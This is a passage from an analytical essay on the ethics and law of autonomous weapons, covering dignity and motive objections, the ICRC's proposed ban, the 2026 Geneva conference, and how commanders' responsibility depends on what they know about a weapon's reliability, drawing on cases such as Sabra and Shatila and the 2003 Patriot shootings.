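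O'Connell wants a person to decide close to the moment of killing. Even setting aside MacIntosh's doubts about reconsidering, how recently someone decided is a poor measure of how well they judged. A cruise missile might fly for two hours towards a barracks that an officer has studied for a week, whereas the guard decides a second before he fires. O'Connell's requirement, read strictly, counts against the missile, unless the officer can recall it, and in favour of the guard. MacIntosh thinks a weapon that strikes in seconds differs only in degree from one that strikes years later.

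He is right that no number of minutes is special. But the facts can change during a long delay, and the barracks may have become a hospital. O'Connell's requirement makes most sense as a safeguard that matters more the longer the delay and the more likely the target is to change. It would then count heavily against mines and hardly at all against a drone that strikes ninety seconds after launch.

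### Dignity

Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, raised concerns about dignity in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He thought it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they would save lives overall. In his view, a machine has no morals and cannot die, so it cannot grasp what it takes from the person it kills. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* also raises this concern about dignity.

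Artillery shells, like autonomous weapons, can't understand anything, so the objection must be about who or what chooses the targets. Sparrow tries to make this precise by following the philosopher Thomas Nagel. He says that waging war justly requires an "interpersonal relationship" with the people we attack, which involves acknowledging whatever makes them legitimate targets. Sparrow thinks that if a machine picks the target, nobody has really decided whether that person should live or die.

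Skerker and colleagues reply that a machine could probably come between the commander and her target in this way only if it were a full moral agent, in which case the machine could acknowledge the target. Sparrow admits there is a difficulty here. Skerker and colleagues also reject his comparison of autonomous weapons to weapons that are evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, because autonomous weapons need not cause the gratuitous suffering that those do.

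An artillery officer has only a very thin relationship with the men in a trench. If that is enough, the colonel's relationship with the rocket crew seems to be enough too, since she has decided that people who are shelling the town may be killed, and her reason applies to each of them. The complaint is more convincing when the target profile has little to do with why someone may be killed. If a drone attacks a man because he is of military age and carrying something long, he can fairly say that nobody considered whether he, or anyone like him, had done anything to lose his right to live.

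### MacIntosh's replies

MacIntosh doubts that being killed by a machine is worse in itself than being killed by a person. Even if it is, he says, using a machine to kill may sometimes be right, just as it may be right to grab a painfully hot doorknob to escape a fire.

In his first case, Islamic State fighters are about to overrun a village whose only defence is an automatic sentry gun. The villagers would surely want to switch it on, and surely they would be right to. Anyone who thinks the ban on delegating killing to machines is absolute would have to tell them to let themselves be killed, which is a serious problem for that view. However, the villagers' wanting to use the gun is poor evidence that using it is permissible, since they might also want to use nerve gas if they had nothing else.

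People who consider indignity a serious harm can agree with MacIntosh about the village, where the attackers are liable and the alternative is a massacre. They would disagree with him where soldiers could do the same job at somewhat greater risk to themselves. The village case doesn't show how much extra risk the soldiers should accept. MacIntosh even suggests that we may have a duty to respect our adversaries' beliefs about dignity, however mistaken, by giving up some of the safety that robots provide.

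In the second case, you are about to be captured and can choose between a quick death from a suicide machine and a slow beheading. You would presumably choose the machine. But the two deaths differ in pain and cruelty as well as in who inflicts them, and you have asked the machine to kill you. The comparison that matters to Heyns is between a machine and a soldier who would kill you equally quickly and against your will.

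MacIntosh does say something about that comparison. A human killer could take pity on you and doesn't, which may add to your anguish, whereas dying at the hands of a machine is more like dying in a natural disaster. Some people would feel this way. But a person who can take pity sometimes does. The gunner whose hands are half raised would surely rather face someone who might spare him, unless the machine were at least as likely to hold fire. (MacIntosh says a suitably programmed machine might listen to your pleas, or set you aside for a human to consider.)

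He also asks why you should mind a machine harming you if you would happily drink water that a drone dropped to you in the desert. One answer is that we owe people little justification for benefiting them. If a stranger leaves food on your doorstep for no reason, you have little to complain about, but if he leaves a bomb there, you are entitled to ask what you did to deserve it.

MacIntosh's two remaining cases concern the dignity of other people. In the first, a victim's dignity might require the killer's death when only a robot can reach him. In the second, a robot executes monsters so that decent people don't have to degrade themselves by doing it. Neither case has much to do with ordinary soldiers. The rocket crew may be conscripts who have committed no atrocity, and the colonel is trying to stop them, not punish them.

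Finally, MacIntosh says that "dignity is a luxury" which must sometimes give way. But Heyns uses "dignity" to mean the worth that gives people a right to life, and in that sense it isn't a luxury. MacIntosh's claim is plausible if dignity means a dignified manner of death, since few people would let a friend die to give an enemy a more dignified death. To answer Heyns, he would have to show that a machine can kill people without denying their worth, and his cases don't show this.

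### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that the problem with delegating killing to a machine is that it lacks motives. In the just war tradition, why people fight has long mattered as well as what they do, and Augustine expected good motives of soldiers as well as rulers. On most philosophical accounts, you can act for a reason only if you have something like beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness. If so, a machine that kills an enemy soldier doesn't do so because he is a threat, or for any other reason.

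Purves, Jenkins and Strawser compare the machine to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but gives no weight to the fact that he is killing people. Most of us would be uneasy about sending him to fight. Armies can't screen out every sociopath, but Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think recruiting sociopaths as a matter of policy would be much worse, and they see a policy of using autonomous weapons as similar.

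Part of this unease is probably about what the sociopath will do when nobody is watching. If we were certain he would always behave as a decent soldier would, sending him would seem less bad, though perhaps still not quite right. Skerker and colleagues add that a machine that can't act for the right reasons also can't act for the wrong ones. If most soldiers kill out of hatred or revenge, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines.

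The argument doesn't apply to artillery, since a shell doesn't choose its victims and we can look to the gunner's reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that a smart landmine, which selects its victims, is open to an objection that an ordinary one isn't, though they add that it might still be an improvement if it spared civilians. But it is strange to think that an engineer introduces a new moral fault by fitting a mine with a sensor to protect children. It seems more natural to say that the engineer had an excellent reason and that the sensor puts it into effect. A soldier who follows rigid orders meets the argument's requirement more easily, provided he follows them for a decent reason, such as protecting the people behind him.

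They think their objection always counts against using the machine, but could be outweighed if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. A commander could therefore include it in MacIntosh's calculation by subtracting some amount for the moral wrong of letting a machine choose whom to kill. In the farmhouse example, a drone with a 2% fault rate has an expected value of 35.2, compared with 10 for the cellars. Launching would still be better as long as the commander subtracted less than 25.2, or about five-eighths of the value of silencing the battery. The disagreement with MacIntosh is then about how much to subtract, which is difficult to estimate from an intuition about sociopaths.

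### What soldiers agree to

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins offer a different explanation for why people find these weapons grotesque. They start from the moral equality of combatants, the traditional doctrine that soldiers on both sides may attack each other, whichever side has the just cause. They model this as a contract among volunteers, in which each soldier gives up the right not to be directly targeted and gains permission to target the enemy.

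They think soldiers give up this right only to agents who can reason morally and who understand the value of human life. These agents needn't be human in principle, but present machines don't qualify, because they have no projects of their own and no sense that they will die. You can't transfer a privilege to something that can't hold it, so a commander who sends a machine to kill enemy soldiers breaks the contract and disrespects those soldiers.

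It isn't obvious why soldiers would insist on this term. A soldier who mostly wanted to survive might rather face a machine that reliably accepts surrender than a frightened nineteen-year-old with a rifle. He would have good reason to sign a contract allowing both sides to use such machines.

The argument also assumes that the commander transfers her privilege to the drone, though nobody thinks an artillery officer transfers his to a shell. If the drone can't hold a privilege, perhaps the commander is exercising her own, with the drone as her tool. Skerker and colleagues could answer that choosing individual people to kill is part of the privilege. But then a crude mine, which doesn't choose anyone, might be less objectionable than a drone that chooses its targets carefully. The guard with rigid orders satisfies the contract because he understands the value of life, though this understanding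 does little to protect his victims unless he is willing to disobey.

Many philosophers reject the equality of combatants. They think the rocket crew are liable because they are shelling a town, not because they agreed to anything. They also think soldiers who defend the town against an unjust attack have lost no rights. Skerker and colleagues don't expect to persuade these critics. They want to explain an aversion that people who accept the traditional doctrine may feel, whether or not the doctrine is correct. They take no position on whether such objections outweigh the good that autonomous weapons might do. Their argument could therefore explain why the weapons disturb people without showing that a commander may never use them.

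### The proposed ban on weapons that target people

The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that are unpredictable, but not all autonomous weapons, according to an ICRC official quoted in Al-Monitor (2026). The ICRC's draft wording would prohibit any lethal autonomous weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents people.

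The ICRC doubts that such weapons could be used lawfully in realistic combat. It also worries that armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify them, and that police forces might adopt them even though human rights law allows force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) adds that people's legal status can change rapidly before a strike, for example when a soldier is wounded.

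Most of these arguments are about consequences and don't depend on whether a perfect machine would wrong its victims. A machine that reliably recognised surrender would remove the worry about surrender but not the one about criminals. A ban can be justified even if it rules out some acceptable uses, because states may not trust one another to keep to those uses.

The ICRC's main precedent is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which it describes as rudimentary autonomous weapons. States first tried to restrict mines and then prohibited them because of their indiscriminate effects. The ban is a good precedent for prohibiting weapons that can't tell a soldier from a child, but a weaker one for prohibiting weapons that can. MacIntosh would accept even landmines if they biodegraded into something harmless.

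The risk of error also supports the ICRC's distinction between people and objects better than dignity does. The ban would not cover the colonel's drone, which searches for launchers, even though the drone would also kill the crew. A soldier killed by a machine gets no more human consideration in a tank than he would on foot. But a machine that targets tanks is less likely to kill the wrong people than one that targets individuals.

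Others support the ban for reasons closer to Heyns's. The Jesuit humanitarian worker Owuamanam (2026), in *The machines must not choose who dies*, opposes any system that attacks people without meaningful human control, and expects automated force to fall hardest on those least able to build or resist it. *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December 2026, renewed the call for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

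### What states agreed in Geneva

By then, the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had held their November review conference without agreeing to such a ban. They had before them a report that their expert group had adopted by consensus on 4 September, according to the UN's automatic transcript. *AI 살상무기, 투명하게 고약한 러시아와 매끄러운 궤변 미국*, a critical commentary in OhmyNews by a writer who attended the conference, points out that the report contained no ban on weapons that target people.

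Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to draft a new protocol. The United States proposed five more years of discussion, with a final report in 2031 and nothing legally binding. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a proposal. The United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

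The conference compromised by giving an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. It settled on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

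According to OhmyNews, the American working paper argues that nobody has shown new prohibitions are needed. It says that autonomous functions can reduce harm to civilians if armies use them well, and that obstructing responsible innovation would be inhumane. It also warns that a binding treaty would constrain only some states, leaving states under different rules. Russia delayed the start of the conference by objecting to observers, complaining that the European Union had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine.

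Britain, which had considered existing law sufficient, joined the consensus. Luke Pollard, one of its defence ministers, said autonomous weapons can reduce the risk to soldiers and help them operate where an enemy tries to keep them out, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. He also said people must remain responsible for decisions to use force.

The American claim about civilian harm is the same as Arkin's argument and depends on the same condition. It would be a good reply to the ICRC's worries about unlawful attacks if the evidence supported it, but it doesn't answer Heyns, who objected even assuming machines would save lives. The warning about fragmentation is accurate but somewhat self-fulfilling, since a treaty would constrain only some states largely because countries like the United States would refuse to join. Supporters of a ban could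 go ahead without those countries. Canada did this with anti-personnel mines after talks under the same convention failed to produce a full ban in 1996, and Norway did it with cluster munitions a decade later.

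## What a commander must know about a soldier or a machine before relying on it

Unless it is always wrong to let a machine kill people, whether a commander may rely on one depends largely on what she knows about it. The same is true of soldiers and allies. Investigators of atrocities often have to decide what the commanders should have known beforehand.

### The militia at Sabra and Shatila

In September 1982, Israeli troops occupied West Beirut, and Israel's leaders wanted to clear Palestinian fighters out of the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps. They gave the job to the Phalangists, an allied Lebanese Christian militia whose leader had died in a bombing two days before. Over the next two nights, the militiamen killed at least several hundred civilians.

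The Kahan Commission (1983), an Israeli inquiry led by the president of the Supreme Court, held the Phalangists directly responsible for the massacre. It found that no Israeli leader had intended it, but that several were indirectly responsible. Some of them said they hadn't expected a massacre, but the Commission rejected this excuse because anyone who knew Lebanon knew that the Phalangists hated the Palestinians and would want revenge for their leader's death. On the evening the militia went in, the army's chief of staff told the cabinet how badly the Phalangists wanted revenge, and a deputy prime minister warned of a slaughter, but nobody called the militia back.

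The Commission found that Ariel Sharon, the defence minister, had disregarded the danger and let the militia in without requiring safeguards, and it recommended that he resign. If the thought of a massacre hadn't occurred to him, the only explanation the Commission could find was that the advantages of using the militia had distracted him.

But the Commission accepted that Israel had weighty reasons for sending the militia, since street fighting would have cost Israeli lives and the Phalangists were better at telling fighters from civilians. If the leaders had recognised the danger, weighed it against these reasons and done everything possible to protect the civilians, the Commission thought there might have been no grounds to criticise them, even if the decision had turned out badly.

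This is close to MacIntosh's view that a commander may sometimes rely on a delegate who could do something terrible. The Commission adds that she must consider the danger and try to reduce it. It is hard to believe that anyone who had considered the danger would have sent the militia in without Israeli soldiers to watch them.

The leaders also had a duty to keep checking what the militiamen were doing. Within hours, Israeli officers at a nearby command post heard reports that the militiamen were killing women and children. The general there, Amos Yaron, cautioned the Phalangists but let them stay in the camps. The Commission recommended barring him from field command for three years.

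### The warnings about Steven Green

Israel's leaders knew about the Phalangists as a group, but Steven Green's superiors had warnings about him in particular. A combat stress team screened Green before he murdered an Iraqi family near Mahmudiyah in March 2006. According to Schieman, Green mentioned four times during the screening that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and he listed his interests on the intake form as "None other than killing Iraqis". The army already knew that he had convictions for drugs and underage drinking. It diagnosed him with antisocial personality disorder and discharged him only after the murders, before anyone had connected him to them.

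Different people had different parts of this information. The recruiters knew about the convictions, the stress team had the form, and the other soldiers in Green's platoon heard him talk about killing. Schieman suggests the soldiers may never have taken him seriously, which is understandable, since many soldiers talk this way and few murder anyone. But the stress team's job was to take such talk seriously, and the battalion commander had heard it from Green directly.

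Green's superiors only had to see that he was unfit to carry a weapon at a remote checkpoint with little supervision, even though nobody could have predicted that he would attack this family on that day. Sharon likewise didn't need to know which families the militia would kill. A commander who launches a drone that confuses tractors with rocket launchers also can't excuse herself by saying that she didn't know which farmer it would hit.

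### "Knew or should have known"

Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under her effective control if three conditions hold:

1. she knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing or about to commit the crimes;
2. she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures in her power to prevent them, stop them or report them for prosecution; and
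3. the crimes resulted from her failure to control her forces properly.

As Schieman explains, the idea that a commander can be liable for what he should have known goes back to the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese general whom the United States executed for failing to prevent atrocities in the Philippines. Under the narrower test in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, superiors must have known about the crime or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a subordinate was committing or going to commit it.

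Suppose a colonel tells her staff not to bother her with complaints about the platoon. She might escape blame under the Protocol's wording, because she may have no information from which to conclude anything. She probably wouldn't escape it under the Rome Statute, because she should have known. The Rome Statute's test is better here, since it gives commanders no reason to avoid finding out.

Green's battalion commander did have information, but a court might doubt that he should have concluded from it that Green was about to commit a crime. No officer was tried for the murders, and Schieman notes that American military law has no specific provision for prosecuting commanders on this ground.

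The doctrine doesn't apply directly to machines, because a drone has no guilty state of mind and so commits no crime for the colonel to answer for.

The words "about to commit" are also a problem. They suit a militia that is planning revenge, but the colonel knows only that her drone goes wrong in 2% of launches. Every launch is culpable if a 2% chance counts as knowing that the drone is about to fail, and almost none is if she must know that this particular launch will fail. We need to ask whether the risk was justified, which is a question about recklessness.

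A prosecutor would therefore have to charge the colonel for her own decision to launch. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, says that people are liable under international criminal law only if they acted wilfully. However, in the case against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted "wilfully" as including recklessness. On that interpretation, a court could convict a reckless colonel. The International Criminal Court might not follow it, because the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge.

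The moral part of the doctrine is easier to apply to weapons. Miller says, in nearly the same words as the Rome Statute, that politicians and commanders are responsible for the harm an unpredictable weapon does if they knew, or should have known, that it was unpredictable.

People call machines unpredictable for several reasons. A commander may know how often a machine fails without knowing when it will fail. She may know how it behaves in tested conditions but not in others. It may have changed since the tests because it learns. Or its designer may know something about it that she doesn't.

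### A known failure rate

When the colonel launches a drone that fails in 2% of runs, she can't know whether it will fail this time. That uncertainty doesn't excuse her if the drone hits a farmhouse, because she knew it could. It also doesn't make launching wrong, since 2% is well below the 12.5% threshold for launching near the farmhouse. If the 2% figure was accurate, the engineers share none of the blame, because they told her the truth.

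Schieman points out that every system has an error rate, including soldiers, who often misidentify targets. The Captor mine must have had one too, so officers had to lay it where few civilian ships would pass.

However, a single rate can hide a pattern. Suppose the drone failed in two of its ten trials at dusk and in none of the other 90. Ten trials are too few to show much, but a colonel who launches at dusk can't just rely on the overall failure rate of 2%. If she has the full report, she should wait until morning, or at least ask why the drone failed at dusk.

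### Conditions nobody has tested

If the colonel knows that her drone has flown only over open desert, and she launches it in an orchard anyway, using it there is normally wrong and she is reckless. She knew that she didn't know what it would do in the orchard, so her ignorance doesn't excuse her.

Schieman thinks a commander's responsibility for a limited machine includes restricting it to settings where she can reasonably expect it to act well. Armies already restrict their soldiers' fire by time, place and type of target, and he thinks they should adapt these measures to machines. In his example of a unit that loses radio contact, soldiers can work out what their commander would want because they understand the purpose of the operation. The Captor mine couldn't, so the officers who laid it had to think of everything beforehand.

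The colonel has a better excuse if she couldn't have known that the conditions were new. Suppose the army certified the drone for "farmland" after testing it only in wheat fields, and she used it in an orchard. She relied on the certificate in good faith, so the officials who worded it too broadly are more to blame than she is. Suppose instead that the enemy disguised a school bus as a launcher that morning, and no reasonable check would have revealed the disguise. Then probably nobody on her side is to blame.

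Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests that commanders work with a machine in trials and simulations to learn what it will do before they have to rely on it. They would then authorise what it may do in an "advance control directive". She compares this to an advance care directive, in which patients decide what treatment they want in case they later can't choose for themselves. The simulation could slow down a cyber defence that reacts faster than people can think, or speed up an underwater patrol that lasts for weeks, so that people can follow the machine's decisions and examine them.

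This is a sensible way to prepare and leaves a record of what the commander knew, but a simulation includes only what people thought to put in it. Devitt admits that such an agreement may not fully explain behaviour that emerges later, and that whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough is an open question.

### Learning after the tests

*Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Hua, 2020) explains why learning machines are hard to predict. Older automatic systems follow "if this happens, do that" rules, while learning systems find patterns in data and change themselves to perform better. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and adjusts based on the results. Some systems can keep learning during use, which helps them cope with new surroundings but makes their behaviour hard to foresee.

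Many machine-learning systems stop learning before they are put to use. If the colonel's drone learned to recognise launchers from photographs and engineers then froze its software, it is still the machine they tested. It may behave strangely in an orchard, but it won't learn new behaviour between missions. If a drone keeps learning on missions, its behaviour can change enough within a month that its test results no longer apply.

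A commander who lets a weapon keep learning knows that its old record is becoming less relevant, so she can't use that record as an excuse. Miller thinks such a weapon may still be acceptable under restrictions, for example if it can't update itself during a mission, carries only a small charge, flies only a few kilometres, or fights in trenches that civilians left long ago. More hesitantly, he allows that greater unpredictability might be tolerable if a country's survival is at stake. Most of these conditions limit how much harm the weapon could do, rather than making its behaviour easier to predict.

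Soldiers also change after the army has assessed them. Green was a poor recruit, and his mental state deteriorated in Iraq. Armies deal with this by having sergeants who see their men every day, and a learning machine needs similar supervision. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the ten projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey doesn't show how many of the systems keep learning. But if one does and nobody monitors it, whoever approved that arrangement is to blame when its behaviour gets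 worse.

Hua also says that learning machines can be inscrutable, meaning that people can't explain their decisions afterwards. But a commander needs an explanation mainly when conditions change. A handler may have no idea how a dog smells explosives but know from long experience that it rarely misses any. Similarly, if a drone has an excellent record in the same kind of orchard, the colonel can rely on it without knowing how its software tells a launcher from a tractor. If she knew that the software looks for long tubes, she would expect trouble on a farm with irrigation pipes.

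### What the designer knows

Sometimes the facts needed to predict a machine's behavior are known, but not to the commander. Suppose the drone's designer knows that it mistakes irrigation pipes for rocket tubes. If he hides this to win the contract, and the colonel has asked reasonable questions, she has a good excuse and he is to blame. If he tells the army but a staff officer forgets to pass the warning on, the staff officer is to blame. If the warning is on the second page of the manual and the colonel hasn't read it, she is negligent.

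Responsibility therefore passes to whoever receives the designer's warning and could act on it. Sparrow's suggestion that a warning makes the army responsible is too simple. A designer who knows that a flaw will kill people, and suspects that the army will ignore his warning, may still be partly to blame for selling the weapon.

Six of the ten officials in the GAO's survey said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations, which suggests that much of the relevant knowledge starts with the project teams. It protects civilians only if the people who use the systems hear about it. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) quotes Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, who says that service members will have to decide when to use these systems and so must understand their limits. He thinks a staff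 shortage could make it harder to teach them those limits. The Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts.

Designers can also try to limit how a buyer uses their product. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a dispute in early 2026 in which the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded with what the association calls "unprecedented coercive actions". A buyer may have good reasons to object to such limits, but if the designer set them because the product isn't reliable enough, a buyer who overrides them can't later claim to have had no warning.

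### The Patriot shootings

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. On 2 April, a Patriot missile shot down an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. In both cases, the system had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile.

The British board of inquiry into the first shooting found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar, were too broad because they covered missiles from around the world when they should have matched those Iraq had. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

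It is hard to blame the crew much for this. They decided to fire, but they had almost no time to check the computer's classification and little reason to doubt it.

The Patriot crews could not have predicted the failure, but some testers had already seen the same kind of problem. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reported that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many training exercises, and its task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the U.S. Army, wrote that tests had also revealed problems with how it classified targets, and that this information hadn't reached the crews' training.

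Planners also knew how crowded the sky would be. The Board counted about 41,000 flights by American and allied aircraft during the main fighting, and nine engagements with Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the Patriots had mistaken one in 10,000 of those flights for a missile, they would have made about four such mistakes. An error rate that would be excellent against mostly hostile targets can be dangerous when nearly all of them are friendly.

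After the first shooting, commanders knew that the Patriot could kill allied airmen. They didn't have to switch it off, because Iraq was firing missiles at their troops, but they had to do more than before to prevent another mistake, for example by changing how much the crews relied on the computer. Whether the second shooting was anybody's fault depends on what they changed in the ten days between the shootings and what else they could have done.

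### Is using an unpredictable weapon always reckless?

These cases suggest a quick answer to Sparrow, who thinks it can be unfair to blame a commander for what an autonomous machine does. The argument is that she is to blame however predictable the weapon is. If it is so unpredictable that nobody could answer for its behaviour, she is to blame for recklessly using it. If it is predictable enough to use, she can't claim that its behaviour was a surprise.

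This works well against careless commanders. It also stops a commander from contradicting herself by saying before the launch that the trials show the drone is safe, and then saying after an ordinary malfunction that nobody can tell what such machines will do.

A commander can use a weapon without being reckless, however unpredictable it is, if the risk is small enough to be justified. Suppose a robot gun with a range of 200 metres guards an abandoned trench, with no civilians within miles. The commander can't say where it will fire, but she knows that the worst it can do is limited. She would still have to consider enemy soldiers who might come forward to surrender.

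The argument also fails when the weapon is predictable. If the colonel's drone has a fault rate of 2% and kills a farmer, she has no excuse, but she needs one only if she did something wrong. If the risk was reasonable, she was justified and isn't blameworthy. Crootof describes such a case, in which a trained and informed operator uses a well-tested, largely predictable weapon that still causes a serious violation of the laws of war. Similarly, the Kahan Commission said that leaders might have escaped criticism if they had properly weighed the danger.

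Finally, the argument assumes that the commander can tell whether her weapon is predictable. Suppose careful engineers tested a drone in every season but missed a rare flaw that appears only when two radio signals overlap, and nobody could reasonably have discovered it. The drone seemed predictable even though it wasn't, so the commander was not reckless to launch it. If launching turns out to have been the wrong choice, she has an excellent excuse.

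Somebody is usually to blame for a bad launch, but a death can follow a good launch without anyone being to blame. Sparrow would find this intolerable if the machine had bombed people who were surrendering. The quick answer doesn't solve this problem, but it shows that commanders can't escape blame just by choosing machines they don't understand.

### How long to keep asking

A commander could nearly always find out more by waiting, but people may die during the delay. We can estimate how much delay is worthwhile. Suppose the colonel has heard that a recent update damaged some of the drones. She thinks there is an 80% chance that her drone is undamaged, in which case it fails 2% of the time, and a 20% chance that it is damaged, in which case it fails 30% of the time. She therefore estimates a 7.6% chance of failure (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30%). That is still below 12.5%, so launching is better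 than using the cellars.

But suppose a technician can tell her in twenty minutes whether the drone is damaged. If it is undamaged, she launches it, with an expected value of 35.2. If it is damaged, she uses the cellars, which are worth 10.

| What she does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Uses the cellars | 10 |
| Launches without checking | 40 − (240 × 0.076) = 21.8 |
| Checks first | (0.8 × 35.2) + (0.2 × 10) = 30.2 |

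Checking is worth about 8.4, roughly a fifth of the value of silencing the battery. If twenty more minutes of shelling would do less harm than that, she should check, and she is negligent if she doesn't. If the shelling would do more harm, she may launch without checking, and she is not at fault for not knowing.

In a September 2026 memo, Pete Hegseth, the American defense secretary, applied a similar principle to weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under the memo, commanders should weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using these weapons, and lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. One military service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change has created a new risk.

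This is reasonable up to a point, since a base without defences may lose people while officials process the paperwork. But much depends on what officials count as the same use. A system that is safe at a desert outpost may not be safe beside an airfield, where it could shoot down friendly aircraft, as the Patriot did.

### What the law requires people to find out

The law divides the duty to know about a weapon among several people. Those who plan an attack must verify the target, choose means that avoid or minimise harm to civilians, and take constant care to spare civilians throughout the operation. Hua doubts that constant care requires any minimum level of human control over a weapon that learns. She favours the legal scholar Alan Schuller's test of whether the weapon's compliance with the laws of war is reasonably predictable.

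Hua thinks Schuller's test is too weak. If engineers could program a weapon to minimise civilian harm, she argues, armies should have to make compliance as predictable as they can, not just "reasonably" predictable. This resembles Simpson and Müller's requirement that the risk to civilians be as low as technologically feasible. That is a good standard for engineers, but a commander can choose only among the weapons she has, and she needs to know whether the best of them is good enough.

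States that belong to Additional Protocol I must also review each new weapon to decide whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Crootof explains that reviewers must reject a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature or that causes unnecessary suffering. A weapon isn't indiscriminate by nature if there is some way to use it that distinguishes lawful targets from unlawful ones. A drone that works only in empty desert could therefore pass. Passing review means only that the drone has some lawful use, so the colonel still has to find out whether she may use it in her situation.

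The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The Federation of American Scientists reported that its 2012 version listed human error, coding errors, lost communications and enemy cyber attacks among the possible causes of failure. Trials reveal some of these causes better than others, since an enemy may attack a weapon's software in a way its testers did not foresee.

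The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires realistic testing, and new tests if learning changes how a weapon operates. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that commanders and anyone else who authorises, directs or operates these weapons must do so with "appropriate care" and must follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. A commander can hardly take appropriate care without trying to learn the weapon's limits.

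It is unclear whether the 2023 text is still in force. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. In a June letter, the American senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would reduce the risks if the new version put weapons into service faster, shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment.

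Frequent reviews are a good idea because the technology changes quickly. But shorter testing would leave more of the testing to commanders in the field, who can ask for a test report but can't run a thousand trials during a battle.

### How much control knowledge requires

Many people would rather require meaningful human control, so that a person can correct a machine's mistakes. Crootof points out that states support this principle without agreeing on what it means, and some proposed definitions require a great deal of knowledge. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who campaign on the issue, said in 2014 that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and be able to stop the attack quickly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked only that operators have enough information about the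 target, the weapon and the context to ensure they act lawfully.

Crootof rejects the stricter definition because it would outlaw many existing weapons. Even a catapult operator could not see everything around the target or call back the stone. She accepts that an operator with more control can usually take more precautions, but she argues that no definition should weaken the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. In her view, states should reject any form of human control that would increase the risk to soldiers and civilians. Her example is a commander who must choose between a precision-guided weapon and a piloted bomber. The guided weapon may be safer for both sides, even though no pilot sees the target.

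This is a good limit on the principle, and it is consistent with MacIntosh's view that control matters because of what it achieves. But it can only settle cases where we know which option is riskier. If the colonel can't tell whether the drone or the platoon would kill more villagers, the ability to call off an attack is valuable because she may have misjudged the drone.

Crootof doesn't think human control would solve the accountability problem either, because a weapon can still go wrong without anyone acting wilfully, even when its operator is well informed. She proposes an international system of "war torts". In ordinary law, a tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, whether or not anyone has committed a crime. Her system would deter serious violations of the laws of war, formally recognise that a state was at fault, and compensate the victims.

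Under such a system, the farmer's family wouldn't have to prove that the colonel was reckless. This is fairer to her too, because it removes the temptation to find her guilty just so that somebody will pay. The system would also give the state a reason to find flaws before its weapons kill people. However, the system Crootof describes covers serious violations. If a court decided that one mistaken strike by a well-tested drone was only an accident, the family might still get nothing, though a state that wanted to treat them fairly would pay anyway.

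### Banning unpredictable weapons

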